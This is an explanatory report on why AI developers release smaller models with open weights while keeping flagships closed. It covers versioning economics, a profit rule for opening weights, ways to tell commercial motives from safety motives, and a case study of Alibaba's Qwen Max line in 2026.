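# Releasing Smaller AI Models Openly While Keeping the Best Ones Closed

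## What it means to open a smaller model and keep the flagship closed

Several companies that build large AI models let anyone download some of them but sell their strongest one only as an online service. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, launched Qwen4-Max, the top model in its Qwen family, this way on 16 November 2026. Customers cannot download the model. They pay $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of a word) and $4.50 per million output tokens to use it, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Small and medium-sized Qwen4 models are to follow as free downloads, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese news item from the same day. Google and the French company Mistral have divided their models similarly.

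In a tiered release, a developer opens some models in a family and keeps the stronger ones closed. It might do this because it needs something to sell, or because it thinks its best model is too dangerous to release openly. The two motives often lead to the same decision, but the difference matters. If the main motive is money, open releases at the frontier (the level of the world's most capable models at a given date) could end without anyone having judged them unsafe.

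### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets them, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

The hardware needed to run an open model varies enormously. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models under the name gpt-oss. The smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open releases. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and needs a cluster of processors to run. Most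 people who use it without going through Moonshot therefore rent it from a third-party host, a company that loads the weights onto its own machines and sells access. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese financial report, found more than ten providers of K3. Many of them are hosts, and the rest are resellers, who pass requests on to other companies' machines.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. "Open source" is a stricter term, and few of these models meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the standard definition. A closed model is one that people can reach only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner.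 In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rank models by how much access outsiders have. The lowest level is models that nobody outside the company can use. Next come models inside a single app, then models behind an API (a paid interface that lets software send requests to a hosted model), then APIs that also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. All of these count as closed because the weights never leave the host.

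A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit or cut off a customer, repair a safeguard and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to AI by capability, lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety training, compress it to run more cheaply, build it into an agent with access to other software, and share the result.

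No one can undo an open release. A website that hosts the files can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual misusers, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it. The developer also can't count on fixes reaching every user, as it could if it ran the model on its own servers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe open release as having "no undo button" in *Beyond the Binary*, a report on how to govern open-weight models. A company can open a closed model at any time, but once a model is open, the company can only decline to open the next one. This is why a change of policy shows up first in new flagships.

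### Four ways to split a family

The commonest split is by size or quality, and Qwen4 is an example: the small models open, the large one for sale.

A developer can also split its releases by time, selling its best model while it is new and publishing the weights once a successor has replaced it. In August 2025, Elon Musk announced on X that his company xAI had released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the year before. By then xAI was selling Grok 4. The delay can also occur within a single generation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of how investors respond to open releases, recounts that OpenAI published a smaller version of its GPT-2 model first and the full version later.

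In a split by licence, anyone can download the model, but the terms of use differ between users. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business article from late August, compared two models from Alibaba's previous generation. The small Qwen3.8-27B had the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any commercial use. The large Qwen3.8-Max was also downloadable, but companies selling access to it needed a separate agreement with Alibaba once their revenue passed a set level.

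Finally, a company may split its releases by type of model, opening its speech or video models and selling its text models, or the reverse. In September 2022, OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, which turns speech into text, while it offered its GPT-3 text models only through an API.

A company can combine these methods or switch between them from one generation to the next. Alibaba restricted its top model by licence in August 2026, then withheld the weights of that model's successor in November.

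### Which model is the flagship?

Here, "flagship" means the most capable model a developer offers to customers at a given date. Others use the word differently, which can change whether a company counts as keeping its flagship closed.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose about their models. They chose one flagship per company as of May 2025, based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society, and classified each company by how it had released that model. They classified five companies as open (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) and the other eight as closed, including Google, because of Gemini 2.5, and Mistral, because of Mistral Medium 3. Yet Google and Mistral also had open-weight models in circulation, and Alibaba's most expensive model was closed.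 Alibaba had offered its Max models only as a service until August 2026, when Qwen3.8-Max became the first with public weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

There were reasons for the classification. Alibaba's entry was Qwen 3, which was newer than the Max model on sale that spring, and capability was only one of the three criteria. Wan and colleagues also note that several of the companies release other models on different terms from their flagship. But the labels alone, open for Alibaba and closed for Google, make the two companies' practices seem more different than they were, because both gave away some models and sold others.

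Counting models by family can also hide whether researchers used open or closed ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the models researchers had used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44 per cent used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. Dunivin reasonably calls Qwen "predominantly open-weight", but the method maps each release to its family, and the data end in June 2026, before any Max model was open. A scientist who paid for Qwen-Max through the API would therefore have counted as a user of open weights. The study does not show how many did.

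Coverage of Qwen4-Max also leaves the meaning of "flagship" unclear. The summary above Stan's article contrasts the model with "earlier Qwen flagships", which implies that those models usually had open weights. If "flagship" means the Max line, open weights had been the practice for only one model and about three months.

### Why it matters who opens the best model

Supporters of open weights say open models limit the power of the few companies at the frontier. The MAIAM proposal opposes open release of the most dangerous systems, but it agrees that open weights reduce dependence on a small number of providers, make it easier for new firms to enter the market, and spread the economic value beyond the incumbents. Mozilla compares the present situation with the early web, when one company tried to control how everyone accessed it.

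Some evidence supports the commercial part of this. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that in one marketplace the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative price and capability, as one would expect if customers treat them as substitutes. They are also close substitutes. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60 per cent as much.

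A rival that close gives customers an alternative if a closed provider raises prices or cuts them off. But open models got that close only because companies published very strong ones. Moonshot released K3 in July and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August. If both companies had opened only their smaller models, nobody could have downloaded either of these. Customers with easy tasks would hardly notice. Those who need the best available model would have only a handful of sellers to choose from, and competition from open models would do the least to restrain those sellers in this part of the market, where they have the most power.

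How much would be lost by closing only the flagship is debatable. The MAIAM proposal would restrict only frontier models and keep lower tiers open to preserve the benefits of openness. That works for local languages, private data and most research. It works less well for competition at the frontier, because the restricted models are the ones that would compete there.

### Telling a commercial reason from a safety reason

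Companies rarely explain fully why they withheld a model. Five signs help outsiders judge the reason, though none is conclusive on its own.

1. Does the line between open and closed follow general quality or a particular hazard? A company protecting its revenue withholds whatever customers would pay most for. A company worried about biological weapons would draw its line at a test of biological knowledge, and might withhold a small model that failed the test while releasing a larger one that passed. The difficulty is that dangerous abilities tend to rise along with useful ones, so a cut by size is consistent with either motive. Thresholds published in advance make the safety reading easier to believe. Wan and colleagues found that seven of their thirteen companies disclosed what level of risk they would treat as unacceptable. Alibaba and Mistral were among those that did not.

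2. Does the licence restrict rivals or dangerous uses? Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Companies using K3 internally are exempt. Huxiu works through the consequence: a startup with $19 million in revenue, all of it from selling model access, owes nothing, while a cloud company with revenue of $10 billion could need an agreement as soon as it offers K3. That clause has nothing to do with danger. A ban on military use would be the opposite case, and Meta put one in its Llama licence, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users ignored it. Because such bans are so hard to enforce, a developer who leaves them out may still care about misuse.

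3. Does the company sell a paid version at once? If it does, it evidently does not think the model too dangerous for the public to use. It may still think the weights too dangerous to publish, since a host can monitor customers and cut them off. This mark is therefore weaker than it looks. It counts for more when the company does little monitoring, or takes any customer who can pay.

4. Does the decision reverse when the market changes? A model does not become safer because a competitor has cut its prices. The Chinese developer MiniMax forbade commercial use of its M2.7 model, then allowed it for M3 below a revenue threshold of $20 million, and it is hard to see a hazard that would explain the change. There is a complication, though. Many safety researchers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models already make possible. By that standard a rival's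 open release can be a sincere safety reason to follow, because the harm is already within reach. Closing again is harder to explain that way, unless the new model is markedly more dangerous than the old.

5. Did hazard tests come before the decision? Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained versions of it for harmful purposes, to find out what an attacker could make of the weights. Bengio and colleagues relay its finding that these versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. The margin over other models was thin. On one test of practical biological knowledge the larger gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Tests like these are good evidence of a safety motive when a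 bad result could really have stopped the release. Tests that a company runs after it has made up its mind are worth much less.

A company can have both reasons, and Alibaba may well have had both in November. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's skill at cyberattacks, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is real safety work, and some of it also makes weights safer to publish. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful training data protected models against later malicious retraining ten times better than defences added after training did. Yet Alibaba kept the weights and put the model on sale the same day, three months after opening its predecessor. PyTorchKR noted that Alibaba's announcement did not mention releasing the Max weights, so outsiders have to infer the reason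 from what the company did.

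## Why a company would give away one model and sell a better one

A company that cared only about profit would often release its small models openly and sell its best one, which is useful to know when inferring a company's motive from its releases. Economists explained part of the reason for this strategy in the 1990s, using software, printers and air fares as examples.

### Two versions, two prices

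Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, argued that sellers of products like this should base prices on what customers will pay rather than on cost. Sellers rarely know what that is, and customers have no reason to reveal it. So sellers offer a better version and a worse one at different prices and let customers choose between them, which economists call versioning.

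Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, give the example of an information seller with 100 customers. Forty are impatient and would pay $100 to have the information immediately but only $40 to have it late. The other sixty are patient and would pay $50 to have it immediately or $30 to have it late. With a single version, the seller does best by charging everyone $50, which brings in $5,000. If the seller offered two versions at $100 and $30, the impatient customers would buy the late one, because they would be getting something worth $40 to them for $30. The immediate version must also be priced at least $10 below what it is worth to them, so it can cost no more than $90. Forty sales at $90 and sixty at $30 bring in $5,400.

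Now suppose the seller gives the late version away, as AI developers do with small models. The impatient customers can get $40 of value for free, so they will pay at most $60 for the immediate version. The patient ones take the free version, so revenue drops to $2,400. Versioning explains why a company would offer a cheaper model, but not why it would charge nothing for it. In this example, giving the late version away is more profitable than selling it only if it earns the seller more than $3,000 some other way.

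Whether adding a worse version raises profit also depends on how much each group of customers values it. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, found that when both versions cost the same to make, adding the worse one raises profit only if the customers who value the full product most get a smaller share of that value from the worse one. Shapiro and Varian's example meets this condition because patient customers value the late version at 60 per cent of the immediate one, while impatient customers value it at 40 per cent. If both groups valued it at 60 per cent, the seller could charge only $70 for the immediate version, and selling two versions would bring in $4,600, less than selling one.

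A small AI model that can summarise an email but can't finish a long programming job meets McAfee's condition, provided that the customers with long programming jobs pay the most. Small models meet the condition less well as they get better at lucrative work. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives a similar test, under which a seller should add a worse version if it would win a larger share of the market when sold alone than the better version would. Both results assume a seller without competitors, but every AI developer has competitors.

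Some sellers make the worse version of a product by deliberately worsening the good one. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) gave the practice its name. One of its cases is a cheap laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990, which was the same machine as the expensive one with a few extra chips to slow it down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). Small AI models mostly aren't damaged goods in this sense, because they cost less to run and many customers would choose them even if every model sold at cost. Delayed releases are closer to damaged goods. xAI saved little by publishing Grok 2.5 a year late, but by then the weights were a poorer substitute for the model it was selling.

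Deneckere and McAfee found that damaged goods can leave everyone better off, including customers. Varian's explanation is that the cheap version may reach people whom the seller would otherwise not serve.

### What a free model can earn

The missing income can come from complements, products that sell better when another product is cheap or free. For example, anyone who downloads a model needs processors to run it, so free models help companies that sell or rent processors. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, which compares two Chinese model launches, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) writes that free software worked this way in the 1990s. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which brought customers to companies selling databases and, later, cloud computing. Taboga expects something similar with AI because most customers want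 a working service, and downloading the weights doesn't give them the search, tools, fast hardware, software to call the model or contracted supplier they need.

A developer can also gain from other people's work on its model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard". He argued that if other companies build on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily fit their innovations into its own products. Many people might contribute. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

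Regulation can also make it more attractive to give a model away. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure duties, but Qiu and colleagues point out in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model. The exemption is therefore most useful for models that a company didn't plan to sell.

### What other hosts take

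But the developer also loses sales to third-party hosts. A host pays for machines, power and staff, but not for training the model, and it owes the developer nothing unless the licence requires payment. When many hosts offer the same weights, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Taboga notes, for example, that the cost of renting processors limited what anyone could charge for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025.

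The developer won't lose every customer, though, because hosts differ. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured the same open models on several hosts and found differences in price, speed, reliability and answer quality. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price didn't show which hosts would answer a given kind of question well. A developer that runs its own model well can keep customers who care about these differences.

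Some of the hosts' customers are also people the developer couldn't have served. Taboga reports that in July 2026, within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity. A company in that position loses little when another host serves the customers it can't.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose a company would make a profit of R by selling access to a model while keeping it closed. Opening the weights would lose it a share s of that profit but bring a gain of G in its other business. The company would then earn (1 − s)R + G instead of R, so opening the weights is more profitable if G is greater than sR.

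The figures in this table are invented, in millions of dollars.

| | Flagship | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| R, profit from access if closed | 400 | 20 |
| s, share lost by opening | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| sR, profit lost by opening | 200 | 16 |
| G, gain in other business | 120 | 60 |
| Total if closed | 400 | 20 |
| Total if open | 320 | 64 |
| Decision | Keep closed | Open |

Releasing the small model openly loses the company a larger share of that model's profit, because almost anyone can host it, but the profit was small to begin with. Releasing the flagship brings in twice as much G, but not enough to make up for the profit lost.

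Cannibalisation, meaning sales that the free small model takes from the company's flagship, reduces G. If the flagship lost 5 per cent of its profit this way, or $20 million, G would fall to $40 million and opening the small model would still pay. The company would break even at a loss of 11 per cent, or $44 million. It could easily lose more than that if its free model were nearly as good as its paid one.

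No company knows s or G before a release. Because an open release is permanent, a company that is unsure has a reason to wait.

Market data support the idea that R is much larger for the best models. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers. It found that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic were expensive and heavily used, while open models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen handled large volumes of cheaper work. Across all models, price and usage were barely related, which suggests that people with valuable tasks will pay for a model they think is better.

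Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted curves to 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 and found that prices for the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years and those for mid-priced models about every 1.55 years. Flagship prices followed no steady downward curve. If this is right, the business of selling access to a small model shrinks fast, and a company gives up little by giving the model away.

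The flagship result is less certain than it looks. Du counted only models above $5 per million input tokens as flagships, so a flagship whose price fell below that would drop out of the group. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, at $1.50, would count as a mid-range model. The fitted curves also account for only 19 per cent of the variation in prices among cheap models and 31 per cent among mid-range ones.

### When the answer should change

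A company can come to benefit from opening a flagship model it had kept closed as R falls. With G at $120 million and s at 0.5, opening starts to pay once R drops below $240 million, which is likely to happen when the company releases a better model. This would explain why xAI released Grok 2.5 openly after Grok 4 was on sale. But G also falls as the model ages, because fewer people want to build on it. If G falls as fast as R, the company has no more reason to open the model than it had at the start.

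A rival can have the same effect by releasing an equally good open model. Suppose this cuts the flagship's R from $400 million to $150 million. Opening the flagship would then cost $75 million, so the company would do it even if G fell to $80 million. G probably would fall, because developers who already have one good free model have less need for another.

How far a rival's open model lowers R is uncertain. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. MIT Sloan reports that open models reached about 90 per cent of the performance of closed ones on release and cost 87 per cent less to run, yet closed models still handled nearly 80 per cent of the tokens. Taboga suggests that customers stayed with closed models because of reliability, the cost of switching, and the wish for a supplier with legal obligations.

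Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 62 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 and 23 per cent in a week of July. Their traffic almost tripled over those six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but OpenRouter's total traffic grew much faster.

Closed models' share of tokens also understates their share of spending. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, according to Taboga. If that gap had lasted until July 2026, closed models' 23 per cent of tokens would have accounted for about 70 per cent of spending. Switching models on OpenRouter takes almost no effort, so these figures are weak evidence about companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google and have built their systems around one supplier.

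The rule also implies that a company with a cloud, advertising or chip business should release more openly than one that depends on revenue from its models. The clearest case is Nvidia, which sells the processors that most open models run on. It has released the weights of its Nemotron models and, for some of them, the training data and recipes.

Share prices provide some indirect evidence. Between the close on 15 July 2026 and the close on 17 July, as investors reacted to Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) fell 35 per cent and those in MiniMax fell 17 per cent. Both companies depend on their models. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses elsewhere, fell by about 1 per cent, and the phone maker Xiaomi rose. Taboga infers that companies with strong complements have less to fear from a new open model. Company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting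 between the United States and Iran came in the same few days, and Taboga doesn't treat the figures as proof of cause. The figures also reflect how a rival's release hurts a company, rather than how a company gains from releasing a model itself.

This prediction has exceptions. Meta earns its money from advertising, yet in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable business, yet all three have released the weights of their best models. A complement raises G only if the free model brings in business, and it isn't clear that free weights help sell advertisements. R may be small for a little-known laboratory because few customers would pay for its closed model.

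### Training costs and the next model

The rule leaves out training cost because, by the time a company decides whether to open a model, it has already spent that money and can't get it back. If T is the training cost, the choice is between R − T and (1 − s)R + G − T, so T cancels out. Estimates from Stanford's AI Index, which Taboga cites, put the computing cost of training at about $79 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI kept closed, and about $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta gave away.

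Cost does matter before training begins. A company that plans to open a model should train it only if it expects (1 − s)R + G to exceed T. It also matters afterwards, because the company has to pay for the next model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the next training run will cost $350 million and the company has no other source of money. If it keeps its flagship closed, it earns $400 million and can afford the run. If it opens the model, it keeps $200 million of that and gains $250 million in other business over the following years. The rule favours opening the model, since the $250 million gained is more than the $200 million lost. But the company will have only $200 million when it has to pay for the run. Unless investors cover the remaining $150 million, it will have to keep the model closed.

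A startup often can't wait for G the way a company with a profitable cloud business can, so free weights depend on someone having an income. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that exploring how to build better models remains expensive. If open developers train on the outputs of closed models, as some closed companies allege, they are relying on research that the closed companies' customers paid for.

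In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) find that much of the gain from openness comes later. They used data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to model companies' decisions about how open to be and outside developers' decisions about what to build on. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate cost. Companies had to make up the rest later, by learning from what outsiders did with their models and using it to improve the next generation.

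That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that companies made the best available choices. Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness so that their model would reproduce companies' actual choices, and they counted whatever short-term benefits couldn't explain as long-term value. If a company released a model openly by mistake, or because its founders believed in openness, their method would count that as an expected future gain. Jamison and Yu also describe an empirical paper by Habibi (2025), which found that the incentive to open may weaken as a model gets closer to the frontier, a pattern that tiered releases would produce.

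### Losses that arrive later

A company that opens a model can also lose future customers. Xu and colleagues study this with a two-period mathematical model. A developer sets a licence fee for its AI model and decides how much to disclose. A customer company adapts the AI model for its own users, and in the second period a rival developer offers an alternative. Openness makes the original AI model easier to adapt, but some of what the customer learns from the disclosures also helps it switch to the rival. Experience with the original, however, gives the customer a reason to stay.

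The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth. If it is worth little, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. If it is worth somewhat more, the developer discloses less, which keeps the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the developer lowers its fee, discloses more and relies on the customer's experience to keep the customer. Openness therefore falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. A company could close its models because its customers had become worth keeping, even if the models were as dangerous as before.

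Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a company to be fully open can leave the public worse off. A company that had kept its fee low to build loyalty might raise it, expecting to lose the customer anyway. But in their economic model, the developer collects its fee even when it is fully open. Nobody else can host the AI model without paying, so the loss that s measures doesn't arise. The argument applies better to documentation and tools than to weights that anyone can download.

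*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator who decides what counts as open source, a developer who decides how much of a general model to release, and a specialist company that adapts it. The regulator's definition affects what the developer releases because meeting it brings legal exemptions. Like the model of Xu and colleagues, this one can show how incentives might work, but it doesn't measure their size.

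Investors seem to react differently to open and closed releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* examined interest rates on US government bonds from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. Around closed releases, the rate on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend. Around open releases, it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points, though the statistical evidence for that rise was weaker. Neither the models' performance nor whether the open models were Chinese explained the difference.

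One possible explanation is that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would push interest rates up. But the study can't separate this from other explanations, such as companies having released open and closed models under different market conditions. Bond rates also reflect the whole economy, while G and sR concern a single company. Share prices would be more informative about individual companies, but those results were too noisy to show whether open releases helped or hurt the large American technology companies.

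## Alibaba: a flagship closed, opened and closed again

Alibaba changed its policy on its best model twice in 2026. It had always sold its top models, the Max line, only as a service. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and in November it withheld those of the next model, Qwen4-Max. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it has more to gain from free models than a company that depends on selling access. Its two reversals are therefore a good test of how much the commercial explanation accounts for.

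The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Launched | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open since 13 August 2026 |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

### Max as a service, January 2025 to July 2026

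The first Max model was Qwen2.5-Max. *Alibaba Qwen 2.5*, a technical primer on that generation, reports that anyone could try the model in the Qwen Chat app and developers could use it through Alibaba's cloud API, but nobody outside the company could download it. Qwen3-Max followed in September 2025 on the same terms. The launch post by Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), included sample code for calling the model through the API.

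Alibaba did publish the weights of two other models it released in the same period as the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max. These were Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which reads images and video, and Qwen3-Omni, which also handles sound. The name Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B indicates that the model has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active, meaning they are used to process any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number roughly determines how much computing each token requires. A model with 235 billion parameters is far too big for a laptop, so the open Qwen models in 2025 were not limited to small ones.

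Alibaba introduced two more closed models, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in April 2026 and Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud summit on 20 May.

Alibaba's Max line had already been closed for fifteen months by the time of the April model, which is often mistaken for the company's first closed flagship. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a newsletter article about the May model, dates the closed top-tier models from late 2025, which is right only if one leaves out Qwen2.5-Max.

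Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model that Alibaba has ever opened, so the company was returning to its normal practice when it kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. Its decision to open Qwen3.8-Max in August needs at least as much explanation.

### What Alibaba published in August

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai in the second half of July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. It put the model on sale on 3 August and promised in the launch statement to release the weights a week later (Alibaba, 2026). It released them on 13 August, along with a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, though eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) dates the smaller model to 14 August.

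Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max accepted text, images and video, and up to a million tokens in one prompt. The downloadable weights handled only text and a shorter prompt, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article from later that month. A rival host could therefore offer a cheaper Qwen3.8-Max but not an equally capable one. Qwen3.8-27B had no such gaps. Alibaba thus kept some features back to sell even when it opened its flagship, the model that mattered most to its income.

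The article also gives scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and combines the results into an index. These are the August scores, with the average cost per test task where the article gives it.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Weights in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.86 | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 | Open |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $2.03 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | | Open |
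| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | $0.54 | Closed |

The last two rows show how quickly a closed flagship can lose its value. Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max in May as its best model. Within three months, the company was giving away a model that scored five points higher and could run on a laptop once compressed. Few customers would keep paying for Qwen3.7-Max for long, because of competition from Alibaba's own free model as well as from other companies. An index is a rough guide, though, and Qwen3.7-Max may well have stayed better at some jobs.

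Later in August Alibaba also released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model with 6 billion active parameters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that it already used the design planned for Qwen4. Outsiders could therefore study much of the new design almost three months before Qwen4-Max went on sale. This makes it unlikely that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max mainly to keep its design secret.

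### Whom the licence restricts

Qwen3.8-27B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba wrote its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max. That licence resembles the equally permissive MIT licence but has two additions.

One addition requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to name the model it uses.

The other applies to companies that have taken in more than $50 million over any twelve consecutive months. They need a separate agreement with Alibaba to sell access to the model or to sell an AI work assistant built on it. eWeek reports that the threshold applies to a company's aggregate revenue. If so, a host with revenue of $60 million would need an agreement even if Qwen3.8-Max brought in only a small part of it. The licence exempts internal use and some tools that do a single job or have nothing to do with office work.

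In practice this restricts large cloud companies, the bigger specialist hosts, and successful makers of coding and office assistants, which could take the most business from Alibaba. A bank with $10 billion in revenue can run the model for its own staff without asking permission. A university doesn't need permission either, nor does a new hosting company with $5 million in revenue. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 works similarly, but its restrictions start at $20 million, so Alibaba's terms were looser.

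eWeek sees the two licences as parts of one sales strategy. Small companies start with the free 27B model, grow, come to need Max, and then reach the $50 million limit, at which point they must pay Alibaba. This is plausible for a startup selling a coding assistant. It is less convincing as an account of businesses in general, since most of them sell neither model access nor AI assistants and would never meet the limit however large they became. Their obstacle is the hardware. Most would have to rent so large a model from a host, and the licence gives Alibaba a claim on the largest hosts.

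*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* expects most users to benefit indirectly, as competition among hosts lowers the price. The licence limits that benefit too, because only small hosts can compete freely. Those with the most machines and the lowest costs have to negotiate with the company they would undercut.

### Alibaba's cloud and its AI losses

On a call with investors on 20 August, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), gave a commercial reason for open models. He said through an interpreter that "a thriving open-source model ecosystem drives greater demand for our cloud computing services", according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. He had just told investors about the release of Qwen3.8-Max, more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models, and more than 300,000 models that other people had built from them.

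Five months earlier, in March, Wu had said that the better the models a company offers as a service, the more attractive its other products become, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That is consistent with Wu's August statement. A company that believed both would keep its strongest model on its own cloud and release the rest openly, as Alibaba did before August and has done since November.

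The cloud business has been growing faster all year. Alibaba (2026) reported in March that cloud revenue rose by 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The figures for the next two quarters in the table come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, a Chinese report on the September quarter results. Amounts are in billions of yuan, each worth about $150 million at the time.

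| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Growth on the year before | 45% | 53% |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud profit (adjusted) | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Loss of AI labs and applications (adjusted) | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Alibaba's AI labs and applications division includes the Qwen consumer app, the office product QwenWork, and the teams that build the models. In the September quarter, its loss was more than twice its revenue. That loss includes the computing used by the consumer app as well as the cost of building models. Alibaba's online shops and cloud business cover it.

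On the August call Wu also said that model and application services were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than 16 billion yuan. That is about 4 billion a quarter, compared with quarterly cloud revenue of 48 billion, though the two figures may overlap. Selling access to models was a small business next to renting out computers, so a modest gain in cloud sales could make up for a large loss of model sales. In terms of the earlier rule, R was small and G could be large. StatementDog also records a target of 30 billion yuan a year by December, nearly double the August rate, so Alibaba intended R to grow quickly.

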